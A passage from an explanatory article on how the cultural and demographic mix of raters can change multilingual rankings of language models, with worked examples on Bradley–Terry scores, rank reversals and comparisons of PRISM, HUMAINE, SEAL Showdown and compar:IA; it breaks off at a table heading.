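# How the cultural make-up of raters changes multilingual rankings of language models

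## How votes become a ranking, and how a different mix of raters can reverse it

A preference ranking orders large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by how often raters choose their answers over those of rival models. The raters may be people or other LLMs. Developers cite these rankings when they release a model, and buyers use them to choose one. The best-known ranking comes from Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard ranked 427 models using 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

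A ranking depends on the raters as well as the models. People in Brazil, Egypt and Korea may want different things from an answer. A rater pool's cultural composition is the share of raters from each country, language or cultural group. Changing it can move a model up or down the ranking even if the model stays the same. Anyone who evaluates models in many languages has to choose the composition or accept whatever mix they get.

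### From votes to scores

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the original voting procedure. A visitor types any prompt, and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor then picks the better answer or chooses "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard where users compare answers during a conversation they are already having with one model, whose next answer appears beside another model's.

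The simplest summary of such votes is the win rate, the share of comparisons a model wins, with a tie counted as half a win. Suppose A wins 40 of 100 comparisons, B wins 30, and 30 end in ties. A's win rate is (40 + 15)/100, or 55%. Discarding the ties gives 40/70, or 57%. Scale AI counts a tie as half a win for each model. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of Arena's votes across 116 languages, does the same but drops "both are bad" votes. How ties are treated affects groups unequally. If one group votes for ties more often than another, its preferences count for less in the total, even when both groups cast the same number of votes.

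A win rate also depends on the opposition, since a model that has met only weak rivals wins often. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, deals with this by giving each language model one score, R, so that score differences predict who wins:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

If two models have equal scores, each has a probability of one half of winning. A 400-point lead gives the higher-scoring model odds of 10 to 1. The units are called Elo points, after the chess rating system that leaderboards borrowed the scale from. Solving the formula for the lead gives 400 × log₁₀(p/(1 − p)) points for a win rate p, so a 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 70 points.

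Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed votes most probable. Only differences between scores matter, so the scale needs a reference point, and Scale AI sets the language model Llama 4 Maverick at 1000. Scale AI states its curve with base e, where the formula above uses base 10, and then multiplies the scores by 400. Taken literally, this means that a 400-point lead on its leaderboard corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1, and that its points are not comparable with Arena's.

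Giving each model a single score is a strong assumption, but it lets a leaderboard predict results for pairs that were never compared. If A beats B with odds of 1.5 to 1, and B beats C with the same odds, the scores imply that A beats C with odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. A leaderboard of 427 models needs such predictions because it has 90,951 possible pairings, too many to collect votes on them all. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists two conditions for the predictions to be reliable: the comparisons must come from an unbiased sampling process, and a chain of comparisons must connect every model to every other. Small language groups easily fail the second condition. Among Italian creative-writing votes, Moondra and colleagues found a Llama 4 model beating a GPT-4.1 model, and OpenAI's o3 beating an Amazon Nova model. The fit ranked all four models even though no votes compared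 a model from one pair with a model from the other.

Arena shows some pairs of models more often than others, so Chiang and colleagues give more weight to votes on the rarer pairs. This evens out the pairs' influence on the ranking but does not change the mix of voters.

### What a confidence interval covers

Every score from a sample of votes carries sampling error. For a single pair of models, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval, which behaves better than the textbook formula when a win rate is close to 0% or 100%. With n comparisons, a win rate p and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

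$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

If a model wins 45 of 100 votes against another model, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate is 36% to 55%, so either model could be ahead. With 450 wins in 1,000 votes, the interval narrows to 42% to 48%, which is entirely below 50%, so the model is behind.

Scale AI uses the bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in its Bradley–Terry scores. It draws a new sample of votes at random from the original votes, with repeats allowed, and refits the scores, repeating this many times to see how much they vary. Chiang and colleagues compared the bootstrap with the "sandwich" estimator, a formula that remains usable when the Bradley–Terry assumptions are wrong. They chose the formula because its confidence intervals were narrower in large samples. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind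 the leaderboard, also computes its intervals with a formula.

When models' score intervals overlap, their exact ranks are uncertain, so Arena prints a rank spread beside each rank. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit. In Arena's mid-November 2026 table, the fourth-place model scored 1507 ± 6. Two models had intervals wholly above that, so its best possible rank was 3. Its worst was 10.

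These intervals describe only how far a score might move if the same kinds of people voted again. Ten million more votes from the same mix of raters would narrow the interval, but a different mix could still produce a score well outside it.

### Pairwise votes, pointwise scores and model judges

Arena uses pairwise votes, in which a rater chooses the better of two answers. In pointwise rating, a rater scores one answer at a time, say from 1 to 10. Chiang and colleagues chose pairwise voting because they saw little hope of holding many strangers to one grading standard. Differences in strictness can distort pointwise averages when each model is scored by a different mix of raters. For example, a lenient group might give two models' answers an average of 8, while a strict group gives the same answers a 6. If lenient raters supply 80% of model A's scores and 20% of model B's, A averages 7.6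 and B 6.4, although each group finds the two equally good. In a pairwise vote, each rater applies the same strictness to both answers, so it doesn't affect which one they choose.

Voters' standards do change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose within the same voters, as far as network addresses can identify them, so turnover in the pool was not the whole cause. The stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat through 2024, when the data are densest. The study compared periods, not cultures, but two groups with different standards would likewise disagree about scores and agree about the winner.

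A pairwise win shows only that a rater preferred one answer to the other, so the winning answer may still be bad. A model can win 70% of its comparisons in a language where raters would reject most answers from both sides. An evaluator who discards the "both are bad" votes will miss this.

An LLM judge is a language model, or a reward model (a model trained to score answers), that rates answers in place of a person. Developers use judges because human preferences are expensive to collect and a model such as GPT-4 can approximate them at scale, according to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024). A judge can compare two answers (pairwise) or score one at a time (pointwise). For open-ended tasks such as chat, developers of multilingual models rely on pairwise comparisons by judges, as Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues (2025) point out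 in *Déjà Vu*. One judge then replaces the whole pool of raters, so whatever preferences it picked up in training are used in place of theirs.

### What "cultural composition" can refer to

No sign-up form measures culture directly. Evaluators record traits that go along with it, and each trait misses in its own way.

Country of residence is the easiest proxy for culture to collect, because it can usually be inferred from a network address. But it groups recent migrants with people whose families have always lived there, and it treats India or Nigeria as one culture. Country of birth groups migrants with others born in the same country, which is misleading for someone who emigrated at the age of two. People with the same first language, such as Spanish speakers in Madrid and Lima, may share little else, and in many countries people grow up with two or three languages and would struggle to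 say which is their first. Ethnic categories vary between countries. "Asian" usually refers to people with roots in South Asia in Britain, but covers a much wider range in the United States. Self-reported religion records only an affiliation, which may involve weekly worship or nothing at all, and Catholics in Poland and the Philippines disagree about many things.

Public vote data often contain less than any of these. The Arena votes that Moondra and colleagues analysed record the language of the prompt but nothing about the voter. Prompt language is an indirect proxy for culture, because many people write to chatbots in a language they learned at school. On Scale AI's platform, English made up 64.8% of prompts, while North America supplied 25.0% of users and Oceania 2.1%, so an "English" group there almost certainly mixes raters from several continents.

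The traits also correlate with others, such as age and education. Of Scale AI's users, 88.6% had a college degree, and the median age was 31. If one country's raters on such a platform are younger or better educated than another's, an apparent cultural difference may be due to age or education. Young graduates from thirty countries are also less varied than a broader sample from those countries would be.

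### An order that flips

Take two models, A and B, and two groups of raters who judge the same answers. The numbers are invented. Group 1 prefers A in 60% of comparisons. Group 2 prefers A in 45%, so it leans towards B. If w is group 1's share of the votes, A's pooled win rate is

0.60w + 0.45(1 − w) = 0.45 + 0.15w

This equals one half at w = 1/3. Above that A leads, and below it B does.

Suppose one evaluator collects 2,000 votes, 1,300 of them from group 1 (w = 0.65). A wins 780 of those and 315 of the other 700, for a total of 1,095 wins, or 54.75%, and a lead of about 33 Elo points. A second evaluator also collects 2,000 votes, but only 400 come from group 1 (w = 0.20). A wins 240 of those and 720 of the other 1,600, for a total of 960 wins, or 48%, and trails by about 14 points. In both samples, A wins 60% of the votes from group 1 and 45% of the rest, so the ranking reverses only because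 the mix of raters differs.

| Group 1's share of votes | A's pooled win rate | A's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0% | −35 |
| 0.20 | 48.0% | −14 |
| 1/3 | 50.0% | 0 |
| 0.50 | 52.5% | +17 |
| 0.65 | 54.75% | +33 |
| 1 | 60.0% | +70 |

In this formula, one percentage point of win rate is worth about 7 Elo points near an even split, so the lead shifts by roughly 7 times the disagreement between the groups in percentage points, times the change in w. Here that is 7 × 15 × 0.45, or about 47 points.

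On Arena's leaderboard in mid-November, a model 47 points below the leader ranked about thirty places lower. On the list of 22 November 2026, 26 points separate first place from tenth, which gives the leader a 54% chance of beating the tenth-placed model. The 15-percentage-point disagreement in the example is invented, so it isn't evidence that real groups differ that much, but a much smaller disagreement would be enough to reorder the leading models.

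The pooled win rate is a weighted average, so it always lies between the groups' own rates. If group 1 preferred A in 90% of comparisons and group 2 in 75%, changing the mix could move A's lead between 191 and 382 points but could not put B ahead. The mix of raters can reverse the order of two models only when the groups disagree about which one is better. It matters most when the pooled result is close to even, because a small change can then reverse the order.

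That guarantee requires each group to cast the same share of the votes in every pairing. Suppose A and B never meet, but both play C. Group 1 prefers A to C in 80% of comparisons and B to C in 75%. For group 2 the figures are 45% and 40%. Both groups rate A above B. Now let group 2 cast 90% of the votes on A against C, and group 1 cast 90% of the votes on B against C. When the votes are pooled, A wins 48.5% against C and B wins 71.5%, so the Bradley–Terry fit puts B about 170 points ahead of A. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses in the total. It can happen on a leaderboard when models are added at different times and the voters change in between, or when raters in some languages see only some of the models.

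A model's rank shift is the difference between its place in one group's ranking and its place in the pooled ranking or in another group's. With more than two models, an evaluator also needs to measure how far whole rankings differ. The usual measure for two complete rankings is Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones give −1. Four models make six pairs, so if two rankings differ only in the order of the top two models, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Swapping two adjacent models changes tau by the same amount whether they are at the top or the bottom of the ranking, and whether they are nearly equal or 100 points apart.

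Moondra and colleagues report that the top five models in their global Arena ranking moved by 5 to 14 places on average in rankings for single language families. Grok-4 fell to last of 52 models in votes for Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic, Hebrew and Amharic. Some of these groups are small, so some of the movement must be due to chance.

### When disagreement looks like a tie

Pooling can also hide a difference completely. Suppose group 1 prefers A in 80% of comparisons and group 2 prefers B in 80%, with equal numbers of votes. Each group's favourite leads by 241 Elo points within that group, but the two models tie in the pool, and more votes in the same proportions will not separate them. The tie does not mean that the models are interchangeable, because whichever one is deployed, one group would prefer the other model's answer in 80% of comparisons.

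The same compression affects a whole table. In Arena's mid-November list, first place led fiftieth by 55 points, which gives the top model a 58% chance of beating the fiftieth. Moondra and colleagues argue that the gap is small because voters' opposing preferences cancel out, not because the models are nearly equal. When they paired opposite votes on the same two models, 72.28% of the 89,193 decisive votes cancelled out.

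The figure is weaker evidence of cultural disagreement than it looks, because ordinary indecision can produce the same number. If all voters had the same taste and each picked the better model of a pair 64% of the time, 36 of every 100 votes would go to the worse model and cancel 36 of the others, so 72% of votes would cancel out. We cannot separate the two causes directly, because the data contain no voter identities, as Moondra and colleagues acknowledge.

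Moondra and colleagues' better argument is that votes agree more within a language. Rankings fitted to single languages or language families had a far wider spread of scores than the global ranking, and wider than rankings fitted to random groups of votes. But they report an increase of two orders of magnitude, which is suspiciously large. If the global scores spanned only 100 points, a hundredfold increase would mean 10,000 points, or odds of 10²⁵ to 1, and no human preference is that firm. A likelier cause is too little data. They fitted rankings of 52 models to groups with as few as 50 votes. A model that wins all of its three or four comparisons has no finite best score, so its fitted score grows without limit. They also tested each ranking on the votes used to fit it, which makes the fit look better than it is, especially for small groups. Opposed language groups may well compress Arena's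 scores, since combining votes from such groups always does, but how much of the compression they cause is still unknown.

### Who votes, what they ask, and in which language

In the invented example, both groups judged the same answers, so only a difference between the voters could explain the reversal. On a live platform, voters also write the prompts, and the models usually answer in the voters' language. A new group of raters can therefore change the ranking through its preferences, its questions or its language, and comparing two groups' win rates does not separate these effects.

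A change at Arena in 2026 shows how this can happen without a plan to recruit new raters. On 12 May the site began counting votes from ordinary one-to-one chats. It had been turning a tenth of these chats into comparisons since March. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the new prompts were longer, harder and more often about coding. None of the new votes was a tie. Arena also found that the new votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one already in the conversation, and it corrected for both. People who come to chat may also differ from people who come to compare models. If a model gained points that month, the cause may have been the change in questions, a change in voters or the lack of ties.

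Language can change a result even when the rater stays the same. Kreutzer and colleagues had one judge, GPT-4o, compare two small models, Aya Expanse 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on 500 prompts translated into 23 languages. Aya's win rate was 21 percentage points below Qwen's in English and 93 points above it in Hebrew. GPT-4o may read some languages better than others, but a change of raters can't explain that gap. If people in Tel Aviv and Chicago had cast the votes, the gap could easily have been attributed to their tastes.

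## Choosing which groups of raters to compare

To find out whether people in Tel Aviv and Chicago prefer different models, an evaluator has to know which votes came from which city. Most public vote data do not include this information. Three projects recorded who their raters were and compared rankings between groups: PRISM, an academic dataset from 2024; HUMAINE, from the recruitment company Prolific; and Scale AI's SEAL Showdown. In all three, how the researchers recruited raters limited which groups they could compare.

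### PRISM: many countries, few people from most of them

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 English speakers through Prolific, which finds paid participants for online studies. They were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. The researchers asked each participant to have six conversations with language models: two about anything, two about their values and two about a subject that divides people where they live. The participant wrote an opening prompt, up to four of 21 models replied, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The conversations took place in late 2023 and the models are long obsolete, but the study is still useful because it shows how much the rankings differed between groups.

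For the rankings, the researchers kept 6,669 conversations from 1,246 participants, with equal numbers of the three types from each person. They turned the ratings into wins and losses. A reply beat another if it scored more than 5 points higher, and closer scores counted as a tie. They then ranked the models by Pairwise Rank Centrality, an alternative to the Bradley–Terry fit. Imagine a walker who stands on one model and picks a rival at random. The walker moves to the rival with a probability equal to the rival's share of wins against the current model, and otherwise stays put. A model's score is the share of time the walker spends on it in the long run. With n models, and p_ij for the share of comparisons that j wins against i, the scores π satisfy

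$$\pi_j = \sum_i \pi_i P_{ij}, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{p_{ij}}{n-1} \ \text{ for } i \neq j$$

where P_ii is the probability of staying put. Suppose A beats both B and C in 60% of comparisons, and B beats C in 60%. The walker then spends 43% of the time on A, 32% on B and 25% on C. If the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, both methods give the same order, and a 400-point lead in Elo points means ten times as much of the walker's time.

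The choice of ranking method matters a little. Kirk and colleagues tried several others, including average win rates and a Bradley–Terry fit, and the rankings agreed with a Kendall's tau of 0.8 to 1.0. With 21 models, a tau of 0.8 means that 21 of the 210 pairs changed order. Most of the movement was in the middle of the table, so a shift of a place or two there between groups means little.

The regional shifts were larger than that. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's palm-2 fell 4 places among US participants, Meta's llama-7b fell 7 places in Asia, and mistral-7b rose 7 places in Africa. These regions are regions of birth, and some of the groups behind them are small and lopsided:

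| Region | Participants born there | Participants living there | Main countries of birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 338 | 386 | |
| Europe without the UK | 313 | 270 | Spain (19) |
| United Kingdom | 292 | 340 | |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 146 | 133 | Mexico (69), Chile (63) |
| Australia and New Zealand | 129 | 149 | Australia (65), New Zealand (64) |
| Africa | 118 | 88 | South Africa (91), Nigeria (19) |
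| Asia without the Middle East | 60 | 18 | India, Japan, South Korea (9 each) |
| Middle East | 50 | 61 | Israel (47) |
| Canada | 50 | 54 | |

At least 42 of the 60 people born in Asia lived elsewhere, and nobody in the study lived in India, China, Indonesia or Nigeria. The "Asia" group consists mainly of emigrants who write to chatbots in English, and the "Africa" group mainly of South Africans. Prolific's membership explains much of this. All 6,584 eligible workers in Africa lived in South Africa, and only 32 of the 196 fluent English speakers in the pool for Asia lived in their country of birth.

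Groups this small give very noisy rankings. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the scores spread fairly evenly over the top ten models, so chance largely decided their order. With 50 participants, there were only about seven comparisons for each pair of models, or some 135 per model. Each model's win rate then has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, or more if each person's ratings resemble one another. The Asian group had at most 60 people. The quoted shifts are also among the largest of nearly 190 (21 models in nine regions), and the extremes of that many noisy numbers would be large even if raters in every region had the same preferences. The drop of 7 places in Asia is therefore weak evidence of an Asian preference. The fall of 4 places in the US is the most believable of the three shifts because it is based on several times as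 many people.

Individuals also differed a lot. In 40 cases, two or more participants got identical replies to the same prompt, and their scores were 35 points apart on average. Eight people who typed "hello" and got the same greeting gave it scores from 21 to 100. When one person rated identical replies within a single conversation, the scores differed by about 6 points on average, so imprecise use of the slider explains little of the spread. Part of it may be that some raters are stricter than others, but a group's average still needs many people to be stable.

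Participants also chose their own topics, so a group's ranking of models can shift because of what the group talks about. People born in the US asked about abortion more often than people from any other region, and one model, zephyr-7b, ranked high in conversations about controversies and much lower in unguided ones.

### When one group picks the model for another

Kirk and colleagues let one set of people choose a model and checked how well it suited others, which measures how much people lose more directly than a shift in rank does. From their US participants, they drew random samples of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people, and also samples of 100 men, 100 white people and 100 people aged 45 or over. Each sample's choice was the model it rated highest on average. The researchers then checked how four audiences had rated that model: the whole US sample, everyone except men, non-white people, and people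 under 45. They repeated the draws many times and compared the whole spread of outcomes. They counted one way of sampling as better than another only if, for every possible rating, it was at least as likely as the other to choose a model that the audience rated above that level.

Small samples picked poor models more often than large ones. Samples of 100 men did worse for the US population than mixed samples of 100. Samples of 100 white people did slightly better than mixed samples for the population as a whole, but worse for non-white people. An evaluator who looked only at the population average would have preferred the all-white samples. The British data gave similar results.

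No model came close to suiting everyone. The most popular model in the US won 45% of the comparisons it appeared in. It usually competed against three others, in which case chance alone would give 25%.

The experiment's census-matched samples contained only a few hundred people per country, and men may have chosen differently because they asked about different things. The experiment also compared groups within one country, but the same procedure would work between countries. Suppose Brazilian votes select model A, and A wins 49% of its comparisons among Indonesian raters, whose own favourite wins 52%. The Brazilian choice would then have a win rate among Indonesians 3 percentage points below that of their favourite. This difference is more informative than a change in rank, because when many models have similar win rates, a model can drop seven places while its win rate barely changes.

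A follow-up study suggests that raters share much of what they prefer. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries to compare versions of Meta's Llama without knowing which was which. Participants preferred a version trained on everyone's pooled ratings to both the standard model and versions that were only given a description of the participant. Training that also adapted to each person's own ratings added very little. The shared preferences included longer and more flattering replies, so agreement between countries does not prove quality. National differences could still matter, because the study did not test whether a model trained on one country's ratings would suit raters in another.

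### HUMAINE: large groups in two similar countries

For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited far more people, but only from the UK and the US. The 23,404 participants compared 28 models. Each participant chose a topic and typed messages that the software sent to two unnamed models at the same time. After at least three turns, the participant picked an overall winner, or a tie, and judged four narrower qualities. The 119,890 judgments amount to about 24,000 comparisons, roughly one per participant.

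The researchers recruited for 22 groups. In both the US and the UK, they used three age brackets and four ethnic categories, plus three political affiliations in the US and five in the UK. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. Because each participant belongs to several groups, the statistical model gives every language model a base score and adds adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. This prevents it from attributing an age-related preference to politics. Adding the adjustments together assumes that age shifts preferences by the same amount for every ethnicity. The model also pulls weakly supported adjustments towards zero. The researchers weighted the groups to match census figures.

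Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. The ranks of the models below it varied most with raters' age. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

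Some of this movement is noise, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart. Prolific's *HUMAINE*, which covers an earlier release with 27 models, also finds the most disagreement between age groups. But it describes disagreement between ethnic groups as moderate and between political groups as low, the reverse of their order in the later release. The gap between 1.5 and 1.3 places is too small to rely on. Prolific also wrote that the demographic differences were not large enough to fundamentally alter the top of the ranking. This fits Petrova and colleagues' results, in which the leader was fairly secure and the models below it changed rank.

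The average difference of 1.3 places for ethnicity doesn't show that culture matters less than age, because everyone in the study lived in one of two rich English-speaking countries and had signed up to the same website. An Asian American in Ohio cannot stand in for someone in Jakarta. Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that studying only two countries limits how far the results apply elsewhere. Country is also not one of the three traits in their model. The only evidence on the effect of country is Magistral's rank among older people, which differed by five places between the two countries, though they share a main language. Magistral is one model, chosen to illustrate the effect of age, but its result shows that a small average difference for ethnicity can occur alongside a larger gap between countries.

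HUMAINE is more useful as a warning about comparing countries. If age alone moves models by almost three places, two national samples with different mixes of ages can produce different rankings even if people of the same age have the same tastes in both countries.

All three authors work for Prolific, which sells access to participants and stands to gain if evaluators decide they need demographically balanced samples. They have released the data, so others can check the analysis.

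### SEAL Showdown: verified profiles, unpublished splits

Scale AI's raters come from Outlier, the platform where it pays people to produce AI training data. Gu (2025) reports in *Introducing SEAL Showdown* that they can use leading models for free in an app and can always decline when prompted to compare answers. Because they are registered contributors, Scale AI can verify their country, language, age, education and profession. Raters who each made fewer than 20 comparisons account for 95.3% of the votes, so no small group dominates.

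Asia has 32.3% of users, more than any other continent, yet most users write their prompts in English. Spanish is next with 9.2%, followed by Japanese with 3.6%. The education figures come from résumés, and Scale AI counts students who are still enrolled among the users with a degree. These users may also judge answers differently from the public, since many of them rate AI output as part of their job.

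Gu summarised the regional results without giving scores or vote counts. ChatGPT led in Europe. On the other continents it tied for first with Claude, and in Africa and Oceania Gemini also shared first place. Scale AI's ranking rule could produce this pattern even without a regional preference for Gemini. Like Arena's best possible rank, the rule counts only the competitors whose whole interval lies above a model's own. Africa and Oceania have the fewest users, so their intervals are the widest and more models can share first place.

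In Scale AI's technical report, which shows the leaderboard as of 20 September 2025, GPT-5 Chat had 1112.6 points overall, Claude Opus 4.1 had 1093.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 1059.8, with margins of error of about 7 to 9 points. We can roughly estimate the margins for each continent by assuming that it has exactly these preferences and that its share of votes equals its share of users. Margins of error are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes, so a continent with a quarter of the votes would have margins twice as wide.

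| Continent | Share of users | Reported in first place | Expected if all continents had the same preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 32.3% | ChatGPT, Claude | ChatGPT, Claude |
| North America | 25.0% | ChatGPT, Claude | ChatGPT, Claude |
| Europe | 20.4% | ChatGPT | ChatGPT, Claude |
| South America | 11.6% | ChatGPT, Claude | ChatGPT, Claude |
| Africa | 8.6% | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini (only just) |
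| Oceania | 2.1% | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini |

The leaders reported on five of the six continents are what we would expect if raters everywhere had the same preferences. Only Europe differs, and one exception in six could easily be chance. The published regional results are therefore not evidence that the continents disagree, though ties in small samples can also hide real differences, so agreement isn't proven.

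Gu also reported that Gemini did better with non-English users than with English users. The non-English group is about a third of the total, so a lack of votes is a less likely explanation. Gemini may write better than its rivals in those languages, in which case the result is weak evidence about their speakers' tastes.

Scale AI's live leaderboard listed 26 models in a copy from 4 March 2026, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Chat and Google's Gemini 3 Flash tied for first place. It gives each model one pooled rank, with no breakdown by country or language. Its vote counts add up to about 334,000, which represents about 167,000 comparisons because each comparison involves two models. If 3.6% of those came from people writing in Japanese, a Japanese ranking would be based on about 6,000 comparisons, an average of fewer than 20 for each of the 325 possible pairs of models.

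Some of the companies whose models Scale AI ranks are also its customers, and Scale AI has promised not to share the votes behind the ranking with outsiders. This makes it harder for developers to tune their models to the leaderboard, but it also prevents anyone outside the company from testing the regional claims.

### Comparing national arenas

A voting site aimed at one country is another way to get a national ranking. The French government runs compar:IA, where visitors compare two anonymous models, much as on Arena. *compar:IA* (2026) reports that by 7 February 2026 the site had collected more than 250,000 votes from a mostly French-speaking general audience, and that about 89% of its data was in French. The project publishes its data and a French leaderboard.

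The differences between that leaderboard and Arena's may not reflect French taste, because the two sites differ in their voters, prompts, languages and methods of pairing models. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses 137,293 French votes from compar:IA, leaving out ties. The site paired the models at random in only 72% of these cases. In 19%, visitors chose the two models themselves, so they knew which models were competing but not which answer came from which. Another 8% were deliberate pairings of a large model with a small one.

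Kirk and colleagues met the same problem when they compared PRISM with Chatbot Arena, and their method is a good starting point. They kept only the 14 models that appeared in both datasets, drew 80 comparisons per pair of models from each, and used the same treatment of ties and ranking method for both. OpenAI's GPT models still did significantly worse in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena, and open models such as zephyr-7b did better. Kirk and colleagues could not say whether this was because of the people, the topics they discussed or PRISM's payments to participants. For compar:IA, an evaluator should also drop the comparisons in which visitors chose the models. These steps remove differences in method but not differences in what people asked.

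One ranking per country may be too coarse for India, because a pooled ranking would depend on how many raters came from each language group. *PARIKSHA* (2024) gives separate human rankings for Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi and other Indian languages. In its Hindi table, GPT-4o, Llama-3 70B and Gemini Pro 1.0 scored highest, with 4.95, 4.85 and 4.80 out of 5. Because raters scored answers one at a time, it is safer to compare the order of the models within each language than the scores themselves.

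### How to divide and recruit raters

Whether to divide raters by country or by language depends on the claim the evaluator wants to make. To claim that users in Mexico prefer a model, the evaluator needs raters who live in Mexico, writing in whatever languages they normally use. To claim that a model is better in Spanish, the evaluator needs Spanish speakers from several countries and should state how many came from each. If both country and language matter, it helps to compare groups that share one and differ in the other, such as Spanish speakers in Mexico and Spain, or French and Dutch speakers in Belgium. Continents are poor groups for either purpose. The "Asia" groups in PRISM and Showdown, for example, have little in common.

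Residents are the right raters for claims about a country. An emigrant who left Nigeria fifteen years ago may judge the grammar of a Yoruba answer well but miss that its advice about banks or schools is out of date. A diaspora sample can still be useful if the evaluator labels it as one. Recruiters should ask raters for their countries of birth and residence, and ask again in the study itself. Kirk and colleagues screened for people who lived in their country of birth, but 12% of participants gave different countries of birth and residence in the survey.

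Online crowdworkers are quick and cheap to recruit, and they may be good enough for comparing the UK with the US. They are a much worse choice where the platform has few members or requires fluent English. In India or Indonesia, that requirement excludes most of the people a multilingual evaluation should represent. A national survey company can recruit in local languages, with quotas for age, education and region. This costs more, so a sensible compromise is to have a few hundred people recruited this way judge the same answers as a group of crowdworkers. If the two groups agree closely, crowdworkers can judge the remaining answers. A public site like compar:IA reaches people whom neither method would find, but they are self-selected.

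Weighting can't make up for groups missing from a sample, so quotas have to be in place before recruitment starts. Kirk and colleagues tried to make their US group match the census, but it contained no Asian women aged 45 to 54 to give more weight to. Rebalancing cut the group from 297 people to 230, and some categories still differed from the census by up to about 7 percentage points.

National samples should also be similar in age and education, or differences in these may be mistaken for differences between countries. Suppose that in both countries, people under 35 prefer model A in 56% of comparisons and older people in 44%. If 70% of the sample in one country is under 35, A's win rate there is 52.4%. If only 30% is under 35 in the other, A's win rate is 47.6%. The models' order reverses even though people of the same age have the same preferences in both countries. Matching the samples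 by age prevents this, as does reporting each country's results by age group, which also shows whether people differ more within the countries than between them.

Countries differ in their mix of ages and education levels. Samples matched on these traits show whether similar people in two countries prefer different models, while samples that mirror each population show which model would win more votes in each country. An evaluator can collect one sample per country and weight it both ways, as long as every category contains enough people.

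When the number of raters is fixed, adding a group makes the others smaller. With 3,000 raters, an evaluator could cover thirty countries with 100 people each, but PRISM suggests that the order of the top models in each country would then be mostly noise. The evaluator could instead cover three countries with 1,000 people each, the number Prolific aimed for in every HUMAINE group. Three well-chosen countries are usually better. The evaluator should name them, and any splits within them, before looking at the votes, because a dataset with enough columns to split raters by will always contain some group in which a favourite model does well.

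## Separating raters' preferences from the prompts and the language

Two groups of raters with the same tastes can rank the same models differently if they ask different questions or write in different languages. For example, a model may rank lower in Warsaw than in Chicago only because it writes clumsy Polish.

What a developer should do depends on the cause. Training on more Polish text can fix clumsy Polish, which Polish speakers would welcome. But if Poles and Americans want different things from the same answer, no single version of the model will fully please both.

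### Nested and crossed designs

As a rough approximation, model A's lead over model B in group g, in Elo points, is a sum:

$$\text{lead}_g = T_g + L_g + P_g$$

Here T is the group's taste for A's answers over B's, L is A's advantage in writing the group's language, and P is A's advantage on the prompts that the group writes. In a nested design, each group judges only its own prompts or its own language, so the evaluator observes one lead per group and cannot separate it into T, L and P. In a crossed design, the groups judge the same prompts and the same answers, so L and P are equal for every group and cancel when the evaluator subtracts one group's lead from another's.

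Take some invented numbers. A leads B by 40 points among Americans writing in English and trails by 30 among Poles writing in Polish, a swing of 70 points. The evaluator then finds people in both countries who read both languages, and has them judge both sets of material:

| | English prompts and answers | Polish prompts and answers |
|---|---|---|
| American raters | A leads by 40 | A trails by 20 |
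| Polish raters | A leads by 30 | A trails by 30 |

Changing the raters moves A's lead by 10 points, while changing the prompts and the language together moves it by 60. To separate the effects of the prompts and the language, the evaluator can translate the Polish prompts into English and have the models answer in English. If A then leads by 25 points among American raters, the prompts account for 15 of the 60 points and the language for the other 45.

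Filling in all four cells can reveal preferences that appear in only one language. Polish raters might object to A only when it writes Polish, perhaps because it addresses strangers too familiarly. The gap between the two groups would then be wider in the Polish column, and an evaluator who tested only English answers would miss this.

Few studies can afford the full grid. The usual choices are these:

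| Design | What raters judge | What an evaluator can learn | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
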